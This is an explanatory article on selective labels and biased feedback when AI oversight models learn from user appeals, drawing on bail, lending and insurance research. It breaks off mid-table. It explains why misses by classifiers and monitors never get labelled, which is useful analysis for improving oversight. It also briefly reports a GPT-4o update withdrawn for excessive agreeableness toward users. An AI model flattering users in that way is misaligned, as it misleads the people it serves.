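# Selective labels and biased feedback when oversight models learn from appeals

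## How an oversight model learns from appeals, and which labels never arrive

An oversight model is a machine-learning model that judges requests, outputs or actions and blocks, scores or flags them. Social networks run such models on posts, banks run them on payments, and AI companies run them on the questions people ask a chatbot and the answers it gives. The models depend on labels, which are examples for which somebody has decided the right answer. They still need new labels after launch, because rules change and users find new ways around them. Labels are also expensive. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts TikTok's manual annotation costs at tens of millions of dollars a month.

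When someone appeals a block, unprompted by the operator, a reviewer looks at the case again and the operator gets a new ruling on a decision the model may have got wrong. These rulings are a natural source of training data, but they cover an unrepresentative sample of the model's decisions, because people appeal for their own reasons and nobody has a reason to appeal some mistakes. A model corrected only through appeals learns from that sample, and an operator who counts appeals to measure the model's performance is relying on the same sample.

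The simplest oversight model is a classifier. It estimates how likely each item is to break a rule, and the operator blocks items that score above a threshold. A reward model instead scores the answers that a language model writes, and developers train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model is usually trained on human judgments about which of two answers is better. When it errs, nobody receives a refusal notice, and the error appears, if at all, as a habit in the language model's later answers.

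With refusal tuning, the language model itself judges requests. Developers train it on requests paired with either a refusal or a helpful answer until it declines some requests by itself, and the refusal serves as the block. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. A monitor reads the agent's steps and flags or halts the suspicious ones, often so that a person can check them.

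### From decision to training label

An appeal is a request from the person affected by an adverse decision to have it reviewed. A report is a notice from anyone that the model let through something it should have stopped.

The loop starts with the model's decision. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), an organization for people who work in moderation, a platform with a working appeals channel then sends the person a notice, often with a link to appeal that decision. Everything later depends on whether the person appeals. A single button brings in many appeals, including hopeless ones, while a long form drives people away. TSPA expects that most blatant offenders won't bother to appeal, and that appeals will lean towards decisions that matter to people and that they sincerely think are mistaken.

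A reviewer then rules on the appeal, usually with the same tools and much the same procedure as in the first review. This keeps the two stages consistent but also makes the reviewer more likely to repeat the original mistake. If the policy has changed since the first decision, the reviewer may well apply the new version, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was wrong when it was made. The ruling is what *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls a proxy label, an observable stand-in for what the decision-makers care about.

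Last, the ruling goes into the training set. Chen and colleagues describe this step at TikTok, which uses labels corrected on appeal as training data. TikTok also gets labels from human annotators, who take the videos on which the labelling model is unsure, and from quality staff, who re-check a sample of the labels that the system accepted automatically. An operator without those other sources gets labels only from appeals.

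The retrained model makes the next round of decisions, which determine who can appeal. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the term "ML model feedback loop" for a system that retrains on cases it has already sorted, and notes that these cases also distort the evaluation if they enter the test data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that when a model gets labels only on the cases it accepts, retraining can end very far from the model that complete labels would have produced.

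### Four outcomes and a running example

A wrongful block stops an acceptable item (a false positive), and a correct block stops a harmful one. A miss lets a harmful item through (a false negative), and a correct pass lets through an acceptable one. Appeals can reveal only whether a block was wrongful (the reviewer overturns it) or correct (the reviewer upholds it). After a pass there is no adverse decision to contest, and a person who slipped a harmful request past the model already has what they wanted.

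Reports can fill part of this gap where a third party witnesses the harm, such as a stranger who reads a post on a social network. But a request to a chatbot typically has only one human witness, the person who made it. User complaints do sometimes expose a chatbot's faults. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) recall that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, about a week after people began posting examples of its excessive agreeableness. That fault affected all kinds of users and made for entertaining screenshots. Dai and colleagues warn that faults that affect few people, or that make dull posts, are much less likely to surface this way.

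The running example from here on uses invented numbers to make the gap easier to measure. A classifier receives 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 are harmful. It blocks 1,000 requests, 600 of them harmful and 400 benign, so it passes the other 1,400 harmful ones. People appeal 20% of the wrong blocks and 5% of the correct ones. The example assumes that reviewers never err and that nobody files a report.

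| Outcome | Requests | Appeals | Labels the operator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful block | 400 | 80 | 80 (block overturned) |
| Correct block | 600 | 30 | 30 (block upheld) |
| Miss | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct pass | 97,600 | 0 | 0 |

The operator now holds 110 rulings, 80 of which overturn the block, so the overturn rate is 73%. The error rate among all blocks, appealed or not, is 40%, because 400 of the 1,000 blocks were wrong. A manager who mistakes the overturn rate for the error rate will think the classifier makes wrong blocks nearly twice as often as it does. Another manager, who assumes that every unappealed block was correct, will divide the 80 overturned blocks by 1,000 and get 8%, a fifth of the true error rate.

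If engineers train the oversight model on the 110 appeal rulings alone, harmful requests make up 27% of its examples, compared with 60% of all blocks and 2% of all traffic. If they also add the 890 unappealed blocks and label them all harmful, 320 of those labels are false.

The misses are a worse problem. The only harmful requests with labels are ones the classifier blocked, so its catch rate on labelled cases is 100%, while its real catch rate is 30% (600 of 2,000). Treating every pass as benign mislabels only 1.4% of passes, but those are 70% of the harmful requests. The labels also lean in one direction. A ruling that upholds a block confirms what the classifier already does, and a ruling that overturns one is a reason to block less, but no ruling is a reason to block a request that now passes.

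### Selective labels, missing at random, one-sided feedback

Labels are selective when the data include the true answer for only some cases, and an earlier decision determines which ones. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. The problem has an older name in medicine, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. It occurs when only the patients selected for a definitive examination get a confirmed diagnosis, which biases estimates of a test's accuracy.

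In one respect an operator with an appeals channel is better off than a court. Guerdan and colleagues separate tasks in which the decision can influence the outcome of interest from tasks in which it cannot. Detention changes what a defendant is able to do. A block does not change whether the request was harmful, so an operator who kept the logs could settle any missing label tomorrow by asking someone to read the request. The label is absent because nobody asked. (Monitors that halt an agent are a harder case, since a halted action never gets as far as its consequences.)

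The harm done by missing labels depends on why they are missing. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, use three standard categories from statistics. Labels are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to anything about the case. They are, confusingly, called missing at random when their absence depends only on recorded features. For example, suppose paying customers appeal twice as often as other users, but within each group wrongly and rightly blocked users appeal at the same rate. The operator can then analyze each group separately and reweight the results. Labels are missing not at random when their absence depends on the true answer even among cases with the same recorded features.

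Appeals will mostly belong in that last class. Two people may send a classifier an identically worded question about a poison, one for a detective story and the other for a purpose they want to hide. Only the novelist is likely to appeal and explain why they asked.

Corbin and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 cases and a model whose precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, was 75%. Precision on the labelled cases came out at 61% when only half the labels of the truly positive cases were missing, and at 86% when only half the labels of the truly negative cases were missing. Operators would like to estimate precision from appeals because it is one minus the error rate among blocks. In the running example, the imbalance between the rates at which the two kinds of label arrive is four to one instead of two to one, and precision on the labelled cases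 is 27% against a true 60%.

Feedback is one-sided when it arrives after only one of the model's two possible decisions. Theorists call learning from such feedback apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), a learner inspects apples one at a time and can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, which makes it unsellable. The paper gives spam filtering as a practical example. Under the formal rule in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner that predicts 1 receives the true label, and a learner that predicts 0 receives no label and records a star in its place. With appeals, blocking corresponds to tasting, but only some blocks produce a label. In the running example, 110 of the 1,000 blocks do.

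An error can last indefinitely when the decision it causes gets no feedback. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes how this happens in systems where a predictor controls which candidates get executed. The predictor blocks a candidate with a low score, so the outcome never appears and nothing corrects the score. An oversight model that learns from appeals has the opposite problem, because it allows a harmful request with a low harm score, nobody appeals, and the score stays low.

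That paper classes such labels as missing not at random. Under Corbin and colleagues' definition, selection by the model's score alone would still count as missing at random, because the score is a function of recorded features. Under either classification, a passed request has no chance of getting a label through an appeal. Reweighting gives labelled cases more weight so that they stand in for unlabelled ones, but appeals provide no labelled passed requests to reweight.

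Reviewing every block would not fix this either. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents in credit checking, describes a feedback process in which analysts review every flagged case but audit only 5% of the cleared ones, so most misses go undetected. In the running example, the same process would find all 400 wrongful blocks but, on average, only 70 of the 1,400 misses.

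### The overturn rate and the error rate

Misses aside, one might still hope that the overturn rate is a fair guide to the blocks. The arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Write e for the error rate among blocks, a_w for the share of wrongly blocked people who appeal, and a_r for the share of rightly blocked people who appeal. Out of N blocks, e·N are wrongful. They produce e·a_w·N appeals, all of which succeed if reviewers never err. The remaining (1 − e)·N blocks are correct and produce (1 − e)·a_r·N appeals, all of which fail. The overturn rate r is the number of successful appeals divided by the number of appeals, and N cancels:

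r = e·a_w / (e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_r)

In the running example the top line is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the bottom line is 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11, which gives 73%. Dividing r by 1 − r puts the formula in a form that is easier to think with:

r / (1 − r) = [e / (1 − e)] × [a_w / a_r]

The odds that an appeal succeeds equal the odds that a block is wrong, multiplied by the ratio of the wrongly blocked group's appeal rate to the correctly blocked group's. In the running example, that is 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if both groups appeal equally often, or if every block is right or every block is wrong. A given overturn rate is otherwise compatible with any error rate between 0 and 100%, depending on the ratio of appeal rates.

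Also knowing the number of appeals does not make the inference valid. Each row below describes 1,000 blocks that lead to 110 appeals and 80 overturned decisions, so the operator's records would be the same for every row.

| Error rate among blocks | Appeal rate of the wrongly blocked | Appeal rate of the rightly blocked | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 3.3% | 73% |
| 40% | 20% | 5% | 73% |
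| 80% | 10% | 15% | 73% |

The case in the bottom row contradicts TSPA's expectation about who appeals, but it is possible. Casual users may simply rephrase a blocked request, while spammers with money at stake may appeal every block.

The overturn rate can also change when the classifier doesn't. If the error rate is 40% and the wrongly blocked and rightly blocked both appeal at 20%, the overturn rate is 40%. If the wrongly blocked appeal at only 5%, it falls to 14%. The overturn rate can even rise when the classifier improves. Suppose the error rate is 40%, the wrongly blocked appeal at 20%, and the rightly blocked appeal at 5%, which gives an overturn rate of 73%. Engineers then halve the error rate to 20%, and in the same month a longer appeal form cuts appeals by the rightly blocked to 1% without deterring anyone else. The overturn rate rises to 83%, and a dashboard that tracked it would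 make the improved classifier look worse.

A field experiment on Reddit shows how much an appeal form alone can change the success rate of appeals. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 880 banned users of a large picture forum who had asked for reinstatement into two groups. Moderators received all 438 appeals in the control group and granted 48 (11%). The other 442 users had to fill in a form about their conduct and the forum's rules before a moderator would see their appeal. Only 131 did so, and moderators granted 42 of their appeals (32%). Random assignment made the bans in the two groups comparable, yet the success rate nearly tripled among the appeals that moderators saw. It hardly differed as a share of everyone who first appealed (11% and 10%).

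The experiment shows that an operator can change the overturn rate a great deal without changing any of the original decisions. It is an imperfect test of the formula, though, because moderators on that forum lifted bans for people who showed that they now understood the rules, which is different from conceding that the ban was a mistake. The form also gave the moderators extra information.

If the operator knew both appeal rates, it could calculate the error rate e. In the running example, 11% of blocks lead to an appeal, so 0.11 = 0.2·e + 0.05·(1 − e), which gives e = 0.4. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, derive the parallel result for reports, in which the true rate of harm in a group follows from how often harmed and unharmed people report. They also note that reporting data alone cannot supply those two rates.

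The records do set lower and upper limits on the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proves that successful appeals can never outnumber wrongful removals, regardless of who appeals, as long as each reversal concedes a real error on the original evidence and under the original policy. In the running example, that means at least 80 blocks were wrong. By the same reasoning, the 30 appeals in which the block was upheld mean at least 30 blocks were correct, so the error rate is between 8% and 97%. Confirmed reports similarly set a minimum for the number of misses, which is zero in the running example because nobody reports any.

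## Lending and bail: outcomes known only for people who were approved or released

Banks had to deal with selective labels long before social networks did. A bank that scores loan applications wants to know who would repay, but it has repayment records only for people who got a loan. For refused applicants, it has just the application form and a credit history. Valdrighi and colleagues call training on the accepted applicants alone the naive solution. The training data then includes little about the kind of applicant the bank refuses, yet the bank will use the model to decide on new applicants of that kind.

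### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Reject inference is the credit industry's name for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same recorded income, debts and credit history. A loan officer approves 600 of them, and 60 of those (10%) default. The lender would use reject inference to estimate how many of the other 400 would have defaulted.

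The simplest method, extrapolation, applies the borrowers' default rate to the refused applicants, which gives 40 defaults. An analyst adds these 400 guesses to the data and retrains the model, but the new model can't learn anything about refused applicants from them because they came from the old model. With reweighting, which credit analysts often call augmentation, each borrower in this group counts as one and two-thirds applicants, and the estimated default rate is again 10%. With a third method, parcelling, the analyst assumes that refused applicants default more often than similar borrowers by some factor. A factor of two gives 80 defaults, but the analyst chooses the factor by judgment and can't confirm it from the bank's records.

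The right guess depends on why the officer refused those 400 people. If the officer chose on a whim, 10% is about right. If the officer phoned employers and refused applicants whose employers hesitated, those applicants might have defaulted at 30%, and the true rate for the whole group would be 18%.

Reject inference is hard to test because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. Jonathan Crook and John Banasik avoided this problem in 2004 by using data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. This let them hide the outcomes of applicants whom a normal policy would have refused, build models without them, and then check the models against those outcomes. Even with a high refusal rate, they found only modest room to improve on a model trained on accepted applicants, and extrapolation achieved none of that improvement.

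Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ran a more artificial test. They took 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment records and simulated ten bank officers, whose decisions depended partly on information that the model could not see. They then hid the outcomes of the loans that the simulated officers refused. Reweighting by recorded features produced about the same accuracy as no correction at all. That is what one would expect when officers use unrecorded information. (Every loan in the data had already passed a real lender's screening, so even the "complete" labels were selective.)

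### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to model unrecorded information in 1979. His selection model has two equations, one for the decision and one for the outcome. In lending they are:

approve applicant i if z_i·γ + u_i > 0

y_i = x_i·β + ε_i, observed only for approved applicants

Here y is how well the loan performs, such as the share the borrower repays. The recorded facts that predict repayment are in x, those that affect approval are in z, and the analyst has to estimate the weights β and γ. The terms u and ε stand for everything unrecorded that affects approval and repayment, respectively. If the officer's hunches help predict repayment, applicants with a high u will also tend to have a high ε.

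Heckman assumed that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and ε has a standard deviation of σ, the expected repayment of an approved applicant is

E[y | x, z, approved] = x·β + ρσ·λ(z·γ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

The function φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ, the area under the curve to the left of t, is the applicant's chance of approval. Their ratio λ is about 0.2 for an applicant with a 90% chance of approval, 0.8 at 50% and 1.4 at 20%. The correction is largest for applicants who were approved despite a low chance, because they probably had something unrecorded in their favor. Without it, the model would link their good repayment to the facts on the form, and would then overestimate repayment by refused applicants with similar forms.

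The analyst first uses all applications, approved and refused, to estimate γ and compute λ for each person. The analyst then runs a regression on the approved loans, with λ as an extra variable, to estimate β and the product ρσ. If the estimate of ρσ is near zero, the officers' private information was only weakly related to repayment.

λ is close to a straight line over much of its range. If x and z contain the same facts, the regression can hardly distinguish λ from the other variables, and the result depends on the unrecorded factors following a bell curve. To avoid this, the analyst needs a variable that affects repayment only through its effect on approval. Income and past defaults are unsuitable. A monthly lending cap might work, because if a branch reaches its cap on the 25th, similar people who apply on the 24th and the 26th get different answers. Such variables are rare because a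 well-run lender tries to base its approvals on what predicts repayment.

### Why private information breaks reweighting

American judges decide at a bail hearing whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They see things that are not in any database, such as the defendant's demeanor and clothes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) imagine judges who never release a young defendant with a certain gang tattoo, which predicts trouble but does not appear in the data.

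Suppose 20 of 100 young defendants with identical files have the tattoo. The judge detains those 20 and releases the remaining 80, of whom 8 (10%) miss their court date. Reweighting counts each released defendant as 1.25 defendants and estimates that 10 of the 100 would have missed court. If 60% of the tattooed defendants would have missed court, the true number is 20. No choice of weights can correct the estimate, because nobody in the released group has a tattoo and the analyst doesn't know that tattoos matter.

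According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026), a single estimate of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness requires that labels be missing at random given the recorded features, and that every kind of case have a real chance of getting a label. The example violates the first condition. Without assumptions about how cases were selected, the data support only a range of estimates.

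Analysts still have to decide how to record outcomes for defendants who were never released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of handling these defendants and treats each as a slightly different idea of justice. One keeps the recorded outcome, which is usually that the defendant appeared in court. Since jailed defendants could not flee, a model trained on these labels may mistake dangerous defendants for reliable ones. Another method assumes that every detained defendant would have fled. A model trained on those labels treats past detentions as evidence of risk and recommends more of the same kind. An operator makes the same assumption when counting every unappealed block as correct.

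### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that avoids guessing what detained defendants would have done. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases to judges at random, a lenient judge releases many defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained, and the court learns how they behaved after release.

Suppose Judge A is the most lenient in a court and Judge B is stricter. An analyst wants to know whether a model would do better than Judge B.

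1. Take all of Judge A's cases. Judge A heard 100, detained 10 defendants and released 90, of whom 18 missed court.
2. Set the model's release rate to match Judge B's, which is 80%.
3. Let the model rank Judge A's 90 released defendants by risk, using only what was known at the hearing.
4. Starting with the riskiest, reclassify released defendants as detained until 80 remain. This takes 10 people, of whom, say, 6 had missed court.
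5. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 80. There are 12, or 12% of Judge A's 100 cases.
6. Compare that with Judge B, who heard 100 similar cases and released 80 people, of whom 15 missed court. Judge B's figure is 15%, so the model did better.

The method works because it only moves people from release to detention. The analyst knows what those people did when free, and knows that they could not have skipped court if detained. Moving someone from detention to release would require knowing an outcome that nobody observed.

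The same restriction limits what contraction can test. Judge A released 90% of defendants, so contraction cannot evaluate a model that would release 95%. All the evidence also comes from one judge's cases, which may be few.

The 10 people whom Judge A detained stay detained even if the model would have released some of them, so the 12% reflects the decisions of Judge A and the model combined. Suppose the model alone would have released 4 of those 10 people and detained the next 4 on its list instead. If 2 of those next 4 missed court, the number of known failures falls to 10, and the 4 newly released people add between 0 and 4 more. The model's own failure rate is then between 10% and 14%. That is still lower than Judge B's 15%, but the range could easily have included 15% if Judge A and the model had disagreed about more people.

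### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea on a large scale. Their data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and went through a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the study's working sample, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, so the researchers had a clear outcome to predict. They trained a model on the released defendants, using age, current charge and criminal record but not race, and tested it on cases it had not seen.

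The model's predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have known about the risk and thought jail too harsh, so these figures alone don't show that they misjudged anyone.

To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at whom judges detain when they are stricter. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was on duty, so the researchers compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had simply detained people at a lower level of risk, all of its extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants.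 Only a third did, and the model rated the rest as safer.

The second group's extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%. If these judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same cut by detaining an extra 2.8% of defendants instead of 6.6%, or detained the extra 6.6% and cut missed court dates by 20.1%. In these comparisons, the extra detainees come only from people whom lenient judges released, so, as in contraction, their outcomes are on record.

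The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and releases some whom the judges jailed. At the judges' release rate, missed court dates fall by 24.7%. If missed court dates stay at their existing level, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4% to 15.4%. For the newly released people, the researchers had to use the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released, which is a form of reject inference. They repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where judges generally also consider the risk of a new offense. At the same release rate as the judges, the model reduced the combined rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 18.8%.

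### Objections to the bail study

The borrowed outcomes are open to the tattoo objection, since the judges may have jailed those defendants for good reasons that the data don't show. The researchers reply that most of the improvement comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and that they can measure this part directly. They also worked out a worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The model then reduces missed court dates by about 14% instead of 24.7%, which is 58.3% of the original reduction, and it keeps 44.2% of its reduction in jailing. The best reason to believe the result is that a good part of the gain remains even under this severe assumption.

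One weakness of comparing lenient and strict judges is the assumption that, among defendants the model rates as equally risky, those released by lenient judges are as risky on average as those released by strict judges. If lenient judges were better at reading people, the model's results would reflect their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, and it predicted the behavior of people released by stricter judges about equally well. They also built a model that imitated the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in the order it suggested worked much better than the judges' actual decisions, so the judges' departures from their usual pattern seem to have been mostly noise.

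Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York judges with a method that allows for judges' private information and their preferences about whom to release. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the resulting estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This more cautious finding is a minimum, so the true share may be higher.

Another objection is that judges may care about more than missed court dates, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They found that ranking defendants by the risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%. The share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail would have risen slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but they report that a different ranking could lower that share and still reduce missed court dates. They chose bail because its legal purpose is narrow.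 Sentencing also involves retribution, deterrence and remorse, so a model that predicted reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily lead to better sentences.

All these figures also depend on judges doing what the model recommends. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that accurate predictions often fail to improve results once an institution starts using them. In a large trial they describe, randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that recommended employment programs for jobseekers, but they largely ignored it.

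### When the experts agree

Contraction requires some judges to release people whom others would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors, addresses the kinds of cases in which every judge detains. Such cases never get labels, so reweighting fails even when the judges have no private information.

Child-welfare hotlines have this problem. A call worker hears an allegation and decides whether to send an investigator. If nobody investigates, the agency usually doesn't find out whether the child was in danger. Every call worker would dismiss some plainly trivial calls, so the investigated cases include nothing like them. A model trained only on investigated cases may then give such calls a high risk score.

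De-Arteaga and co-authors propose treating expert agreement as a label. Where experts consistently decline to investigate, the analyst records the case as low-risk and adds it to the training data. In bail, consistent detention would count as evidence that the defendant would have failed if released. The model then learns something the experts already know instead of extrapolating to cases unlike any in its training data. In later work on a child-welfare hotline, De-Arteaga and co-authors had to estimate agreement statistically because normally only one worker screens each call.

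The method's weakness is that experts can agree and be wrong. Call workers might all dismiss complaints from a certain kind of caller, and the added labels would then teach the model to do the same. De-Arteaga and co-authors accept this, and recommend training on the labels only when there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. Otherwise, they suggest using the labels for evaluation. For example, an analyst could train one model with the extra labels and one without, then have people examine the cases where the two differ.

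### Learning from differences in leniency

Contraction uses only the most lenient judge's decisions, while later methods use everyone's. The earlier lending example shows how. The first officer approved 600 of 1,000 applicants who looked alike on paper, and 60 defaulted. Suppose a more lenient colleague handles another 1,000 such applicants, approves 800 and sees 120 defaults. If the bank assigned applications at random, the two groups should be equally risky. The colleague's 200 extra approvals therefore brought 60 extra defaults, a rate of 30%. The bank could not have worked out that rate from either officer's own default rate (10% and 15%) alone.

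Economists call the officer's identity an instrumental variable: it changes who gets a loan, but it has no connection with how risky the applicants are. This is the kind of variable that Heckman's model needs. Chen, Li and Mao study when it can recover the default rate of all applicants, including those whom nobody approved. Let D be 1 for an approved applicant, Y be 1 for a default and Z be the officer. Among applicants with the same recorded features, their formula is

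P(default) = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two officers the formula reduces to the difference in defaults per applicant divided by the difference in approval rates, or (0.12 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 30%.

Chen, Li and Mao prove that this equals the true rate only under a further condition. Unrecorded facts may make the assigned officer matter more for some applicants than for others, but how much the officer matters must be uncorrelated with the applicant's risk of default. The applicants about whom the officers differ must therefore be typical of all applicants in their risk of default. This is implausible if the officers are competent, because they would both approve the best applicants, both refuse the worst and differ about those in between.

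Without that condition, the records give only a range for the default rate. At least 12% of applicants would default, because that many defaulted on loans the lenient officer approved. If all 200 people that officer refused would also have defaulted, the rate is 32%. The strict officer's records allow anything from 6% to 46%, so they don't narrow the range further. In Chen, Li and Mao's simulation, models trained to do well in the worst case within the range were more accurate than models trained on the single estimate, even when the condition for the single estimate held. The researchers suspect that dividing one noisy estimate by another made the single estimate unstable.

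*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, a study of New York by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), uses differences in judges' leniency to estimate the average risk of a group of defendants. If cases were randomly assigned to a judge who released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among the people released would be close to the average risk of all defendants. Real judges are stricter, so the researchers extrapolate from their release and misconduct rates. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants have misconduct rates of 10%, 12% and 14% among those released, a straight line through those points gives 16% at full release. The closer the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone, the less the estimate depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

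### What carries over to appeals

Lenders learn outcomes only for the people they accept. In an appeals process, the labels come instead from people the oversight model refused, and only from those who then appealed.

| Setting | Who gets a label | Who may hold unrecorded information | Can anyone find the missing answer later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approved applicants | Loan officer | No, because there was no loan |
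| Bail | Released defendants | Judge | No, because jail prevented the outcome |
| Appeals | Blocked people who appeal | Person who appeals | Usually, by reading the logged request |

The two filters cause different problems. The classifier blocks requests using a score that the operator can look up, so private information like the tattoo doesn't affect the first filter. But its fixed threshold gives requests below it no chance of a label, whereas human judges usually leave at least some overlap between labeled and unlabeled cases. Private information affects the second filter, because people who appeal often know whether the block was wrong. Heckman's model could represent that filter with an equation for the decision to appeal, but it would need a variable that affects whether people appeal and is unrelated to whether the block was wrong.

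Operators can easily assign appeals to reviewers at random, but they learn less from this than researchers learn when defendants are randomly assigned to judges. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict judge would detain, which produces outcome labels that would otherwise be missing. Lenient and strict reviewers rule on the same appeals, so leniency only changes how many blocks are overturned. If one reviewer overturns the block in 80% of randomly assigned appeals and another does so in 60%, the operator learns that the rulings are inconsistent and that some of its labels must be wrong, but it learns nothing about people who never appealed.

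To learn about blocked users who don't appeal, the operator has to vary the ease of appealing. The randomized appeal form on Reddit came close to this. In the running example, 1,000 blocks led to 110 appeals and 80 overturned decisions. Suppose the operator offers a one-click appeal to a random half of blocked users, and per 1,000 blocks this produces 200 appeals and 120 overturned decisions. The easier process then added 90 appeals, of which 40 (44%) succeeded, compared with 73% of the original appeals. The operator can conclude that the people who already appealed were not typical of those who appeal only when it is easier. It can't take 44% as the error rate among all blocks unless the additional appellants are typical of everyone blocked. Without that assumption, the operator can only narrow the possible range for that error rate from 8–97% to 12–92%.

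Contraction uses the most lenient judge's records to test stricter rules, because bail labels come from releases. An oversight model's labels come from blocks, so an operator would instead use the records of its strictest version to test more lenient ones. If reviewers had ruled on all 1,000 blocks in the running example, the operator could take any classifier that blocks only some of those requests and count how many wrongful blocks it would remove and how many harmful requests it would let through. With appeals alone, the operator can do that for only 110 of the 1,000. The operator also can't use the records to test a classifier that would block additional requests, which is necessary to catch the 1,400 misses.

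Expert consistency is the easiest method to borrow and probably the riskiest. If reviewers always uphold blocks of a certain kind, an operator could label unappealed blocks of that kind as correct. But the reviewers saw only appealed blocks, and their agreement may reflect a shared mistake, as it can among hotline call workers. Here, though, the operator can check by reading a sample of the unappealed requests.

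## Insurance denials and fraud findings: what audits of unappealed cases found

Officials in two American programs checked decisions without waiting for appeals. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide federal health coverage for older people and refuse millions of requests for treatment a year. In Michigan's unemployment insurance program, a computer system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The two programs had similar appeal records in the years that officials checked, with people contesting fewer than one in ten decisions and most of those who did winning. But about 13% of the insurers' denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules, while Michigan reversed 70% of its unappealed fraud findings.

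### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed sum per patient, so the insurer can profit by paying for less care. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. KFF, a health policy research organization, counted 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, 7.7% of all requests (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. The insurers, which hear the first appeal themselves, overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, at least in part.

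That makes about 380,000 successful appeals, 91,000 unsuccessful ones and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If every overturn corrected an error and every upheld denial was right, the error rate among denials could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%, by the same reasoning as in the running example.

Figures for 2025 are even less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate even a minimum error rate. The apparent fall from 81% to 67% may not be real, because the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members. Kaiser Permanente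 overturned only 40% of appealed denials, and its members had appealed just 1.6% of denials in 2024. Weighting by membership probably gives those few appeals more influence than a plain count would.

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay, using data from 19 insurers for June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the share of denials that people appealed for each kind of care. The last column below uses the same calculation as before.

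| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible error rate among denials |
|---|---|---|---|
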